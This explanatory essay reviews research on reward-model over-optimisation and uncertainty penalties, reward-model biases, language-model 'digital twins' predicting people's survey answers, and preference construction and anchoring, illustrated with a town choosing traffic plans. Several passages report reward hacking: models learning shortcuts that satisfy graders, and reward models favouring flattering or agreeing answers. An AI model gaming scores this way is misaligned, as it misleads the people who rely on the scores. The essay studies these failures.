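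The two curves did not rise and fall together, as they would have if the cheap judge had scored every answer too high by the same amount. Yang and colleagues think the model learned shortcuts that work on any question. For instance, opening every answer with a bulleted summary could satisfy the criterion "well-organized" whatever the answer contains. An AI whose traffic plans were graded against a checklist might similarly learn to include a paragraph on fairness in every plan, even when the plan is unfair.

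The researchers removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single shortcut would always work. On science questions, this raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. But even with half of the criteria removed, the score fell 16 points from its peak.

These failures are not universal. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. The top-scoring answers were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. In one of the six, the chosen answers showed the classic pattern of improving and then getting worse as the model chose from more answers. In three others, choosing the highest-scoring answer was from the start worse than choosing at random. One of those three used Nemotron-340B, so even a very large reward model can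 fail this way. The reward models' ordinary accuracy predicted the failures almost as well as a test of only the top scores, which is encouraging for developers who have only the ordinary tests.

But 32 answers is a narrow search. A fault in the top thousandth of scores would affect about 3% of choices from 32 answers and 63% of choices from 1,000. The tasks were also standard, such as maths and general knowledge. In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues gave one reward model the same maths answers in an unusual format, without the questions. It then did best when choosing among four answers rather than 64, and its accuracy was 6 percentage points lower when choosing among 256 than among four. The clear failure disappeared when they restored the usual format and put a placeholder where the question had been, so the unusual format was probably at least part of the cause.

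None of these experiments measured endorsement. Yu and colleagues and Gui and colleagues relied on correct answers or automatic checks, while Gao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used a stronger model as the judge. The results show that scores can fail when an AI searches beyond familiar examples, but the town can't use them to estimate how far a reward model would be from its residents' real views on permits. Gao and colleagues add that the labels people give can also differ from what they want, since raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked. Their experiment leaves out this second source of error, but a reward model for traffic plans would have both.

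### Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliarity

One precaution is to penalize the AI for drifting from the answers it gave before training. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked no better than stopping the training early.

Another is pessimism, which lowers each option's score in proportion to how uncertain the score is. Yu and colleagues do this by turning round an idea from research on exploration. Programmers who want a game-playing program to explore sometimes reward it for reaching situations that it predicts badly, because poor predictions are a sign that the situation is new. Yu and colleagues subtract points for the same thing, and call the method "caution". It works as follows:

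1. They take a finished reward model and record the internal numbers that one of its layers produces for each answer. These numbers describe the answer in terms of the features the reward model uses.
2. They train a second, smaller network to predict those numbers, using only ordinary answers to ordinary questions. Nobody has to label these answers as good or bad.
3. When a new answer arrives, they compare the prediction with the real numbers. The error is small if the answer resembles those the second network has seen, and larger if it doesn't.
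4. They subtract λ times this error from the reward model's score and choose the answer with the highest result.

In symbols, where r(a) is the original score and e(a) is the prediction error:

$$r_{\text{cautious}}(a) = r(a) - \lambda\, e(a)$$

Suppose a bus lane scores 2 with an error of 0.1, and the permit scheme scores 4 with an error of 3. After subtracting λ times the error from each score, the permit scheme still leads by 2.5 to 1.95 if λ is 0.5, but the bus lane leads by 1.9 to 1 if λ is 1. The higher-scoring option changes when λ is about 0.7.

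Pessimism goes further than correcting for luck. The formula for expected quality pulls every score towards the average, so it would raise an unfamiliar plan's score from −4 to −0.8. Pessimism would lower that score, because it is designed to count uncertainty against a plan.

Yu and colleagues trained the second network only on answers to school maths problems, and then used it on all three of their tests. These were the results:

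| Test | Reward model alone, at its peak | Reward model alone, 512 answers | With the penalty, 512 answers | Penalty alone, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on every test, and on GSM8K it more than reversed the decline. The last column shows the results of ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most familiar-looking answer. Surprisingly, this did better on the two harder tests than combining the penalty with the score. On BigBench-Hard, the score was so misleading that ignoring it gave the best result.

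Familiarity was a good guide partly because the questions had right answers and a required format. In one example from the paper, a short, correct answer in the right format ranked 976th out of 1,000 by the reward model's score and first after the penalty was applied. But if the town picked the most familiar-looking plan, it would build another bus lane.

### How good are the estimates of uncertainty?

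How well a penalty works depends on how well it measures uncertainty. Many researchers train several reward models on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to combine their scores: take the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. If three models give permits 7, 4 and 1 and all of them give the bus lane 2, permits rank first by average score (4 to 2), but the bus lane ranks first by lowest score (2 to 1). Under the third rule, the ranking depends on the multiple.

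Models that learned from the same ratings can also make the same mistake. If all three give the permit plan a high score because it is long and detailed, their agreement is not evidence that residents would like it. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such groups of models reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

One of the methods that *RewardUQ* examines tracks uncertainty about each weight directly. Every comparison between two plans that differ on a feature reduces the uncertainty about that feature's weight. In the simplest case, if the uncertainty starts at 1, then 99 comparisons between plans that differ by one unit reduce it to 1/√(1 + 99), or 0.1. No pair of road and bus plans differs in whether the price changes overnight, so the uncertainty about that weight stays at 1. This gives the town the warning it needs, but only if the underlying language model represents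 a floating price as a distinct feature.

*RewardUQ* compared this method with three others and found that none was consistently best. The size of the underlying model and whether developers had already trained it to score answers mattered more than the choice of method. Gains shrank as models got larger, which the paper attributes to the larger models' overconfidence. The paper tested the estimates on a standard benchmark, so its results don't show how reliable they are when an AI is searching for high scores. An overconfident model would do the most harm in such a search, because the penalty would be too small for the plans whose scores are least reliable.

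Reward models also make mistakes that have little to do with unfamiliarity. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, favoured short answers and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

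The models also favoured answers that agreed with the user. Fein and colleagues took only questions where a model had picked the right answer by itself, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then picked the suggested answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

The researchers reduced some of these biases with a simple method. For length, they compared a model's internal numbers for long and short correct answers, found the direction in which they differed, and removed it before the model calculated the score. The same method worked for expressions of doubt and for a bias towards answers in certain positions in a list. It didn't work for agreement with the user, because removing that direction also made the models less likely to agree when the user was right. The researchers also couldn't easily remove a weaker tendency to reward the writing style of particular language models.

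A penalty for unfamiliarity wouldn't catch this kind of bias, since a flattering answer can be entirely familiar. The penalty and the bias could also add up. If the town's AI admitted it wasn't sure how residents would take to a nightly price check, the permit scheme could lose points both for being unfamiliar and for the AI's stated uncertainty.

### The cost to good new ideas

The main objection to pessimism is that it lowers the scores of good novel proposals as well as bad ones. Residents have never rated anything like the permit scheme, or like a plan to close a random half of the town's streets each morning, so both could receive the same large penalty. Only their original scores could then separate them, and the penalty was applied because those scores are unreliable for such plans.

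Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats ordinary best-of-N selection in a simplified setting, but the proof relies on an assumption that excludes this problem. It divides an answer's features into those the reward model judges correctly and those it may misjudge, and assumes that true quality depends only on the first group. Anything unfamiliar about an answer can therefore mislead the reward model but never make the answer better or worse. For permits, this would mean that residents don't care about the nightly price check, the reselling or anything else that makes the scheme new. The researchers acknowledge the simplification and don't present the setting as a realistic model of language.

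In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) found that too much pessimism can produce worse results than ordinary training. They trained language models against a reward model and measured the results with a separate gold reward model. Ordinary training reached a peak score of 1.20, while training for the worst plausible reward, a strict form of pessimism, reached only 0.79.

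Their alternative is to be pessimistic about regret, meaning how far a choice falls short of the best choice in the same circumstances. Suppose residents' true approval of permits could plausibly be as high as 7 or as low as 1, and their approval of a bus lane is 2 in either case. A planner who compares the worst outcomes builds the bus lane, because 2 is higher than 1. A planner who compares the worst regrets chooses permits, because they could fall short by at most 1 point, while the bus lane could fall short by 5. The researchers' regret-based method peaked at 1.43.

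Unlike ordinary pessimism, this approach accounts for what is lost by rejecting a good new idea. But it depends just as much on knowing what is plausible. If residents' approval of permits could be as low as −10, the worst regret from choosing permits would be 12, and the bus lane would win again. We can't tell from the town's old ratings which lower limit is right.

Yu and colleagues answer the charge of excessive caution differently. They argue that an earlier method was "overly conservative" because it limited how far the whole range of chosen answers could move from the AI's usual ones. It therefore treated all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model was likely to misjudge them. Their own penalty is calculated separately for each answer, using the reward model's own features to measure how unfamiliar it is. An answer that is unusual in a way that doesn't affect those features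 should receive only a small penalty.

Their results give this some support. On GSM8K, the best accuracy was 82.6% with the penalty and 79.3% with the reward model alone, so the penalty improved the best result as well as preventing a decline. The choice of features also mattered. When the researchers used a random network's features to measure unfamiliarity, accuracy with 512 answers was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for their own version.

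This shows that their penalty is less blunt than its predecessors, at least on these problems, but it doesn't answer the objection for something like permits. Unlike a new way of laying out a correct sum, permits are unusual in ways that residents care about. The better the reward model's features capture what matters to people, the more unfamiliar the permit scheme will look, and the larger its penalty will be.

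λ is also hard to set without knowing the right answers. On GSM8K, the best results came from giving the penalty most of the weight but not all of it, while on the harder tests it was better to ignore the reward model completely. The researchers could see this because they had an answer key. The town has only its record of earlier novelties. If it had a reward model's score for the bike-hire scheme from before anyone tried it, it could compare that score with what residents came to think. A few such comparisons would give only a rough idea of λ, and they might not apply to a market in driving permits.

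Fresh judgements would help more. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting new ratings as the AI's answers change, and retraining the reward model on them, should reduce the damage from over-optimisation, though they didn't test this. For the town, this would mean asking residents about permits, and the AI would need to decide when to ask, act or wait. Until residents have answered, the AI can report the score and the uncertainty separately. Otherwise, the council can't tell whether a cautious score of 1 belongs to a familiar plan that residents find mediocre or a new one that they might love.

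## Can a language model answer on a person's behalf?

The town's AI may come up with hundreds of plans, far more than residents have time to judge. A language model might be able to answer for them. The AI gives the model everything Ruth has said in past surveys, adds a description of the permit scheme, and asks how she would rate it. Researchers call a model used this way a digital twin. A reward model usually learns one set of scores from all the raters combined, while a twin is meant to predict how Ruth's rating would differ from her neighbour's.

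A language model also has relevant information when a feature is new. An analyst's table of weights has no entry for a nightly price check, but a language model has learned from a lot of text in which people complain about changing prices. The model will always produce an answer, so researchers check how good its answers are by hiding some of a person's real answers and having the model predict them.

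### Five statements about abortion

The most encouraging test comes from generative social choice, which aims to let a voting process generate new alternatives. In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents for their views on abortion. The participants answered four questions in their own words and summarised their position in three sentences. They then rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), and explained each rating.

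The researchers call the step that predicts one person's rating of one statement a discriminative query. It is a single request to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and it works as follows:

1. The prompt tells the model that somebody is filling in a survey and asks for that person's most likely next answer.
2. It lists the person's written answers, followed by four of the example statements with the person's ratings and explanations.
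3. It adds the fifth statement, and the model assigns a probability to each rating from 0 to 6.
4. The prediction is the average of the seven ratings, weighted by those probabilities. If the model gives a rating of 4 a 60% chance and a rating of 5 a 40% chance, the prediction is 4.4.

The researchers hid each statement in turn for each person, producing 500 predictions that missed the real ratings by 0.93 points on average. When two real ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. The figure was 83.3% for pairs in which different people had rated the same statement, where knowing which statements were more popular could not help. Predictions that did not depend on who was answering would get 50% on those pairs, so the model's predictions distinguished one person from another.

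Fish and colleagues then used the model to write new statements. In each of five rounds, they looked for a statement that 20 of the remaining participants would rate highly, added it to the list, and set aside the 20 people predicted to like it most. If every prediction were exact and the model always found the best statement, this process would guarantee that whenever 20 people would all rate some other statement at 5 or higher, at least one of them would also rate a statement on the list at 5 or higher. The same would hold for every other rating level.

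A new sample of 100 people rated the five statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible, and 84 of the 100 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one person gave a rating below "well".

The researchers used people's own ratings to match them to statements, so the figure of 84 shows that the five statements covered the range of opinion well. It doesn't test whether the model could have predicted which statement each person would prefer. The model did predict the original participants' ratings, but those participants never saw the new statements. The task also seems to have been fairly easy. When the researchers simply gave GPT-4o all the written answers and asked for five statements, 78 of the 100 people gave their assigned statement one of the top two ratings. Assigning a different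 statement to each fifth of the people also wouldn't settle a town's traffic policy, which has to apply to all residents.

The 2025 follow-up by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, works from whatever people have already written, such as comments on a town forum, and limits the total number of words instead of fixing the number of statements. Its guarantee also allows for mistakes. If every predicted rating is within β points of the truth and the model still finds the best statements, the original guarantee weakens by 2β points, because the process may underrate a statement people would love by β and overrate the one it gives them instead by β. With β at 1, people who would all rate some statement at 6 could end up with statements they rate at only 4. An average error of 0.93 doesn't ensure that every prediction is within 1 point, since individual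 errors can be much larger than the average.

The paper tests the new version on online reviews of two kinds of medicine and on suggestions from 41 people for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. It did better than four simpler methods, but the results were judged by another GPT-4o prompt, not by the people who wrote the comments. The judging and predicting prompts were supposed to estimate the same opinions, yet the correlation between their ratings was fairly low, so at least one of them must often have been wrong. The paper also considers having a model invent entire city projects that would appeal to voters and fit a budget, but concludes that GPT-4o could not do this.

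When the stakes are high, Fish and colleagues suggest that a town check the model's predictions with a vote. Participants would vote on the model's statements alongside ones that other participants have written. The group would adopt the model's list only if no large enough bloc preferred a statement left off the list.

### Nineteen tests of digital twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave twins a much harder test. They used a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans had each answered more than 500 questions on subjects such as personality, reasoning and spending. They gave each person's answers to a language model, GPT-4.1, then asked both the model and the person new questions in 19 preregistered studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including people's attitudes to hiring algorithms and their willingness to share particular news articles.

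The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error, as a fraction of the scale. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's. This is close to 1 if the twins reproduce the differences between people, and 0 if their answers have no linear relationship to those differences. The third column below converts accuracy into points on a seven-point scale.

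| What the model had about the person | Accuracy | Average miss, in points out of a possible 6 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All their earlier answers | 0.748 | 1.51 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 1.52 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 1.60 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 2.23 | 0.00 |

Giving the model more than 500 answers about a person reduced its average error by less than a tenth of a point compared with giving it no personal information. The improvement over giving it 14 demographic facts was small enough to be due to chance.

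Correlation improved more than accuracy, and the researchers give an example of how this can happen. Two people of similar age and background rate how little control they feel they have over their lives, and answer 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics alone might answer 3 for both. Twins built from all the data might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is still one point off, but the two people are now in the right order. The town could use twins like these to get some idea of which residents are more likely to favour the permits, but not to learn whether any of them do.

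The researchers tried several other language models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but this made little difference, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.23. The personal data may be part of the problem, because even a long survey apparently contains only limited information about how someone will answer an unrelated question. When the researchers trained an ordinary machine-learning program on the same data and up to 650 people's real answers to each new question, the correlation between its predictions and everyone else's answers stayed below 0.29.

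Peng and colleagues identify five ways in which the twins distorted people's answers:

- *Insufficient individuation.* The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers the model gave with no personal data than to the real person's answers.
- *Stereotyping.* They were closer still to the answers of a model that had only the person's demographics.
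- *Representation bias.* Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate politics and religious attendance.
- *Ideological bias.* The twins' answers expressed more trust in other people than the participants did, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring.
- *Hyper-rationality.* On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to have perfect knowledge, and they more often gave the answer a careful reasoner would give.

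Several of these distortions could make the permits look more popular than they are. Some people in Delft missed that the cap on trips would hold even if demand grew, but a twin would probably take this into account. A twin might also treat the nightly price check as a few seconds of work, when the real Ruth came to dread it.

People tend to stay with whatever choice they get by default. The twins strongly reproduced this tendency in a well-known experiment but failed to reproduce it in a new one. Peng and colleagues think this is because language models' training text includes published results. A twin can therefore look accurate on familiar questions by repeating published findings, but there are none for a plan that nobody has thought of.

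### Why the results differ

Some studies of twins disagree because they calculate different correlations. Suppose residents all like staggered school hours, feel lukewarm about another bus lane and hate the peak-hour charge, with only small differences between them. A model that predicts the same three ratings for everybody will correlate highly with each resident's ratings across the three plans. But for any single plan, its correlation across residents will be zero, because it never predicts that one resident will like the plan more than another. Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who built twins of about 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews, reported correlations much higher than 0.20, but Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated them across questions. A town that wants to find out who would object to the permits needs the correlation across people.

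This explains little of the gap with the abortion study, because that study's 83.3% also compares different people's ratings of the same statement. If both sets of answers followed normal distributions, a correlation of 0.20 would correspond to ordering two people correctly about 56% of the time. The comparison is rough, partly because Fish and colleagues left out pairs with equal ratings, many of which would have been close calls on a finer scale, but the difference is too large for measurement alone to explain.

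A more likely explanation is how closely the hidden question resembled the information the model was given. Before it predicted someone's rating of a statement about abortion, GPT-4o was given their views on abortion at length and their ratings of four similar statements. The twins in the 19 studies had to predict, for example, an opinion on hiring algorithms from answers about personality and spending.

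Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) also measured correlation across people in *Synthetic Personalities*. They built twins of 500 participants in a long-running German household survey, hid 183 randomly chosen questions, and gave the models the answers to up to 766 others. The best correlation was 0.59, up from 0.30 when the same model had only demographic facts. In one set-up, personal data raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the study by Peng and colleagues. Because the questions were hidden at random, a hidden question about someone's job will often have closely related questions among the visible ones. The survey also asks about many plain facts, such as work and housing, which tend to constrain one another.

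Opinions on abortion may also be unusually well organised. If someone writes that abortion is a private medical decision, a reader can guess most of their ratings of statements on either side. People have argued about it for decades, so language models have learned from many examples of which views go together. Residents haven't yet formed camps over tradable driving permits, and it may be hard to tell from Ruth's other opinions which camp she would join. The evidence for this explanation is weaker. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political questions than on others, so being political isn't enough to make a topic predictable. None of these studies varied how organised opinion was while keeping the distance between the new question and the person's earlier answers the same.

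### Moving further from what people have said

Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2023), in *Using LLMs for Market Research*, looked at both short and long distances. They gave language models, mainly GPT-3.5 Turbo, the kind of hypothetical choices used in conjoint surveys and estimated how much the simulated customers would pay for each feature. In the October 2025 version, they called the results "realistic and comparable to estimates from human studies". In the April 2026 revision, they describe them as sometimes comparable but often inaccurate. Some estimates had the wrong sign, as if customers would pay to avoid a feature they want.

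The researchers then fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on people's answers to an earlier survey. This brought its answers closer to those of real customers, even for features that the earlier survey had not covered, as long as the type of product and the population stayed the same. They found no similar improvement for new types of product or for differences between groups of customers. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and a newer one might answer more accurately even before fine-tuning. But if the same pattern held for traffic, a survey about peak-hour charges could help a model predict residents' views on a charge that varies by weekday, but might not help it with permits if residents don't group them with other kinds of road pricing.

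The more recent *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) uses only purchase questions, taken from the same dataset as Peng and colleagues used. Each question shows a product and a price, such as a box of 30 Capri Sun drinks for $9.43, and asks whether the person would buy it. The system learned from 20 people and 20 products which survey answers matter and how to use them. The researchers then tested it on 30 other people and 20 other products. Participants had answered the purchase questions twice, so the researchers could also see how often people gave the same answer both times.

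A small language model given a person's full survey record correctly predicted 57% of the first set of purchase decisions and 56% of the second. Given only seven of the person's survey answers, about spending habits and a taste for unusual brands, plus instructions on how to apply them, it got 62% and 63% right. Most of the record apparently didn't help the small model, or even made it less accurate. Larger models given the full record scored about 60%. The participants gave the same answer both times in 85% of cases.

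The model could infer less about particular people than even the 62% suggests. The researchers fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, to product details and scores for each person's spending habits and brand tastes. It predicted 68.5% of decisions correctly, and still got 65.2% when they gave it the wrong person's scores, so most of its success came from the products and prices. They also tried their approach on questions about biases in reasoning and detected no benefit from personal information, but with at most 20 people in that test, they could have missed a small one.

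### Would an interview work better?

Perhaps surveys ask the wrong questions, and a twin needs to be built from a conversation. Park and colleagues found that twins built from interviews were considerably more accurate than twins built from demographics, but the interviews covered many of the same subjects as the test questions. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, tested twins of homeowners on things the interviews had not covered. Each interview lasted about half an hour and was about replacing windows and doors, and about one company that sells them. An AI interviewer asked 139 people follow-up questions, while another 154 people answered a fixed list of questions. Each person's twin then predicted how that person would rate two of the company's mailers and two of its commercials.

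On a five-point scale, twins built from demographics alone missed by about 1.1 points on average. Adding the interviews and some personality questions reduced the average error to just over 1.0. People who talked to the AI interviewer spoke for nearly twice as long as those given the fixed list, but their twins were no more accurate.

The researchers also asked the people and their twins to explain their answers. The twins' predictions were worse when a person's reasons were unrelated to the interview, and when the twin's reasons differed from the person's. People often reacted to an advertisement on impulse, whereas the twins' explanations were more analytical. This resembles the hyper-rationality that Peng and colleagues found.

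When a twin was also given the person's reaction to the other mailer or the other commercial, its average miss fell to 0.85 points. Among people who had talked to the AI interviewer, this improvement was more than three times as large as the one from the interview and personality questions. Even when the twin was given the person's written comments on the advertisement it was rating, its average miss was 0.74 points.

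If this applies to traffic, the town would learn more by asking Ruth about one similar scheme than by interviewing her about her life. But the less a plan resembles anything residents have reacted to before, the harder it is to find a similar scheme. For a new kind of plan, the most similar one might be another version of the same plan, and the town would still have to explain the new idea to her.

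### Predicting the town instead of the resident

A council may care less about whether Ruth supports an option than about average support among residents. Averages are easier to predict in one respect, because if Ruth's twin overestimates her support and her neighbour's twin underestimates his, the errors can cancel out.

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result of this kind. The researchers, some of whom work for Colgate-Palmolive, used 57 surveys in which 9,300 people saw descriptions of personal-care products and said how likely they were to buy them. When asked for a rating from 1 to 5, language models mostly chose 3. So the researchers had the models write a sentence or two about whether they would buy the product instead, and used a second model to measure how close the text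 was in meaning to reference sentences for each of the five ratings.

This worked well for ranking the products. Even two halves of the same survey panel don't agree perfectly on which products are most appealing, and the models' average ratings correlated with the panel's about 90% as strongly as one half of the panel correlated with the other. The models needed the customers' demographics to do this. Without them, the figure for one of the two models was only 50%.

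These were new ideas for a familiar kind of product. The 90% measures how well the model predicted which ideas would do better than others, so a model that rated every idea half a point too high would get the same correlation. That error may not matter to a town choosing between two versions of the permit scheme, but a vote on whether to have permits at all depends on the absolute level of support.

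Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer differed from the people's average by about 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers calculate that this makes it about as accurate as the average answer of ten real people. If approval of the permits follows a normal distribution and residents are evenly split, an error of that size would lead the town to expect 64% in favour or 64% against. Adding more twins wouldn't fix this, because the error comes from tendencies that the twins share. The town could do about as well by explaining the scheme to ten residents chosen at random and asking whether they approve.

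## Does describing a new option reveal a preference or create one?

When residents are asked about a new option, the explanation they need first, the form of the question and the first number it mentions may all help produce their answers. Psychologists call this preference construction, meaning that people form a preference while answering instead of reporting one they already held. Asking ten residents may therefore have less of an advantage over consulting any number of twins than it seems to.

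### Choosing and pricing

The classic evidence comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), in which people considered pairs of bets worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone who already preferred one of the bets should have put the higher price on it.

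The students chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they then asked a higher price for the long shot. The opposite reversal happened in only 6% of the cases where they had chosen the long shot, so carelessness can't explain the pattern. Indifference can't explain it either, because students who reversed had rated their original preference as just as strong as those who didn't.

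Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The prices fit this explanation, since students asked on average $3.56 more than the long shots were worth but 7 cents less than the safe bets were worth.

These bets were imaginary, so in another experiment 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel. The experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider before giving final ones. They still priced the long shot higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of an interview, one student said "Yeah" when asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices. He had chosen a nearly certain 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600 points three times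 in a row, and had also put the higher price on the 1,600-point bet three times in a row.

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the finding in Las Vegas, including with bets that lose money on average. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments designed to discredit it, but found the reversals too. Some economists now attribute much of the effect to noise in people's answers. People are unlikely to ask much more than $4 for a bet that pays at most $4, but a mistaken price for the long shot can be far higher. If so, people may have had a preference all along, but an AI that inferred it from their prices would still often pick the wrong bet.

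The town could easily run into the same problem. Suppose a peak-hour charge would reliably save residents ten minutes, while permits would give them a small chance of selling their spares for a lot of money. Residents might choose the charge when the council asks which scheme they want, but put a higher value on the permits when it asks what each scheme is worth to them in pounds. Both questions are fair, and neither contains misleading information.

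### The first number people hear

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard and a cordless trackball. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they named the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy something at that price. For the keyboard, students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above the trackball, so they knew which was better but apparently had little idea what either was worth to them.

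People may partly remember the market prices of keyboards, so the researchers also tested a sound that has no market price. They played 132 people a 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones and asked whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents or, in another group, for 50 cents. Participants then named the payment they would need to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60. Both groups raised their prices for longer sounds in similar proportions, but their prices didn't converge over nine rounds.

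The relationship between seconds and cents was real, but its overall level depended on a number the experimenters had picked. An analyst who saw only one of these groups would find the relationship tidy and might well conclude that it measured how much people dislike the noise.

Talking to other people doesn't necessarily help. When groups of six to eight people bid against each other to be paid to listen to sounds, bids converged within each group but still differed between groups that had started with different numbers. For the 60-second sound, the average bid was 67 cents after a low starting number and $2.11 after a high one. A residents' meeting about permits could similarly settle near whatever figure came up first.

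The first number people saw also kept influencing them after they had seen others. In a further experiment, people heard three different unpleasant sounds, with suggested payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in that order or in reverse. By the third sound, everyone had seen all three numbers. Those who had started at 90 cents and just seen 10 still asked for 63 cents, compared with 45 cents for those who had started at 10 and just seen 90. If this carries over to traffic, correcting the first leaflet about permits may not undo its effect.

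The same paper has a more encouraging result. Ninety students saw a number taken from their social security number, then said how much they would want to be paid to hear a much longer version of the noise. Those with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average and those with low numbers for $3.55. But when they ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by seconds or dropping an ice cream, the number made no detectable difference to its rank. So Ruth may be able to say whether she would rather check a price every night or sit in traffic for another ten minutes, even if any figure she gives in pounds is close to arbitrary.

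Sometimes even the direction of a preference is unclear. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec) reports three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

### How anchoring has fared

Researchers call the pull of an earlier number anchoring. Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. In 2012, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found no significant effect for any of six products. Maniadis, Tufano and List then repeated the experiment with the annoying sound and reported that the effect had failed to replicate there too. Uri, Joe and Leif dispute that conclusion in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a 2013 post on the blog Data Colada. They argue that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones.

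Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, investigated why the product experiments disagreed. They varied where the starting number came from, how they recruited participants and what they said the exercise was for, but none of this mattered much. In their three experiments, each extra dollar in the starting number raised what people would pay by 19 to 26 cents. Asking people to recall what they had paid for similar things didn't weaken the effect. When the researchers pooled their first two experiments with three earlier ones, only the 2012 data showed no anchoring. The effect was stronger when the starting numbers covered a range of prices people might plausibly pay.

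A much larger review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, gathers 2,601 results on all kinds of judgement. Answers were about 0.8 standard deviations higher after high starting numbers than after low ones, and the effect stayed large after corrections for unpublished failures to find it. It was smaller or absent when the starting number was random or when people had money at stake. In *Replicating anchoring effects*, Collins quotes a replication paper that calls the effect on prices real but "quantitatively" small.

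The town should therefore expect much smaller differences than the threefold ones in that first classroom. If an extra pound in the leaflet moved answers by 20p, residents who read about permits at £12 a week would offer about £2 more than those who read about permits at £2. That would still matter for a scheme that costs Ruth £4 a week. The weak results for random numbers are only limited reassurance, because residents have good reason to treat a price in a council leaflet as a hint about what permits ought to cost.

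### The case for preferences that already exist

Plott drew a different conclusion from laboratory experiments. In 1996 he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, according to which people have consistent preferences but have to discover them through practice, feedback and real consequences. On this view, people's first answers in an unfamiliar situation are impulsive and easily swayed, but with experience their choices become more stable and begin to reflect what they wanted all along. A survey of people who have just heard of permits would then measure real preferences badly, and the remedy would be to give people more experience before surveying them.

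In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig developed a theory of such learning and simulated it in an online experiment. People learned with the biases the theory predicts, but made even more errors than it predicts. In the theory, the losses from bad choices shrink over time but needn't disappear. For example, someone who wrongly decides that they hate something will stop trying it and never find out they were wrong. The experiment supports the claim that people can discover an existing preference, but it can't show whether Ruth has one about permits.

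In 2008, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson made the bolder argument that people can have inherent dispositions towards things they have not yet met, or that nobody has yet invented. On his view, these dispositions lie dormant until the person encounters the thing. He accepts that context affects choices but thinks researchers have concluded too much from this. For example, a shop can probably push a shopper who is choosing between soft, medium and firm pillows towards medium by adding an even firmer one. But after a few nights, the shopper's comfort will depend little on the label, and the disposition to find that pillow comfortable or uncomfortable would have existed before anyone made it.

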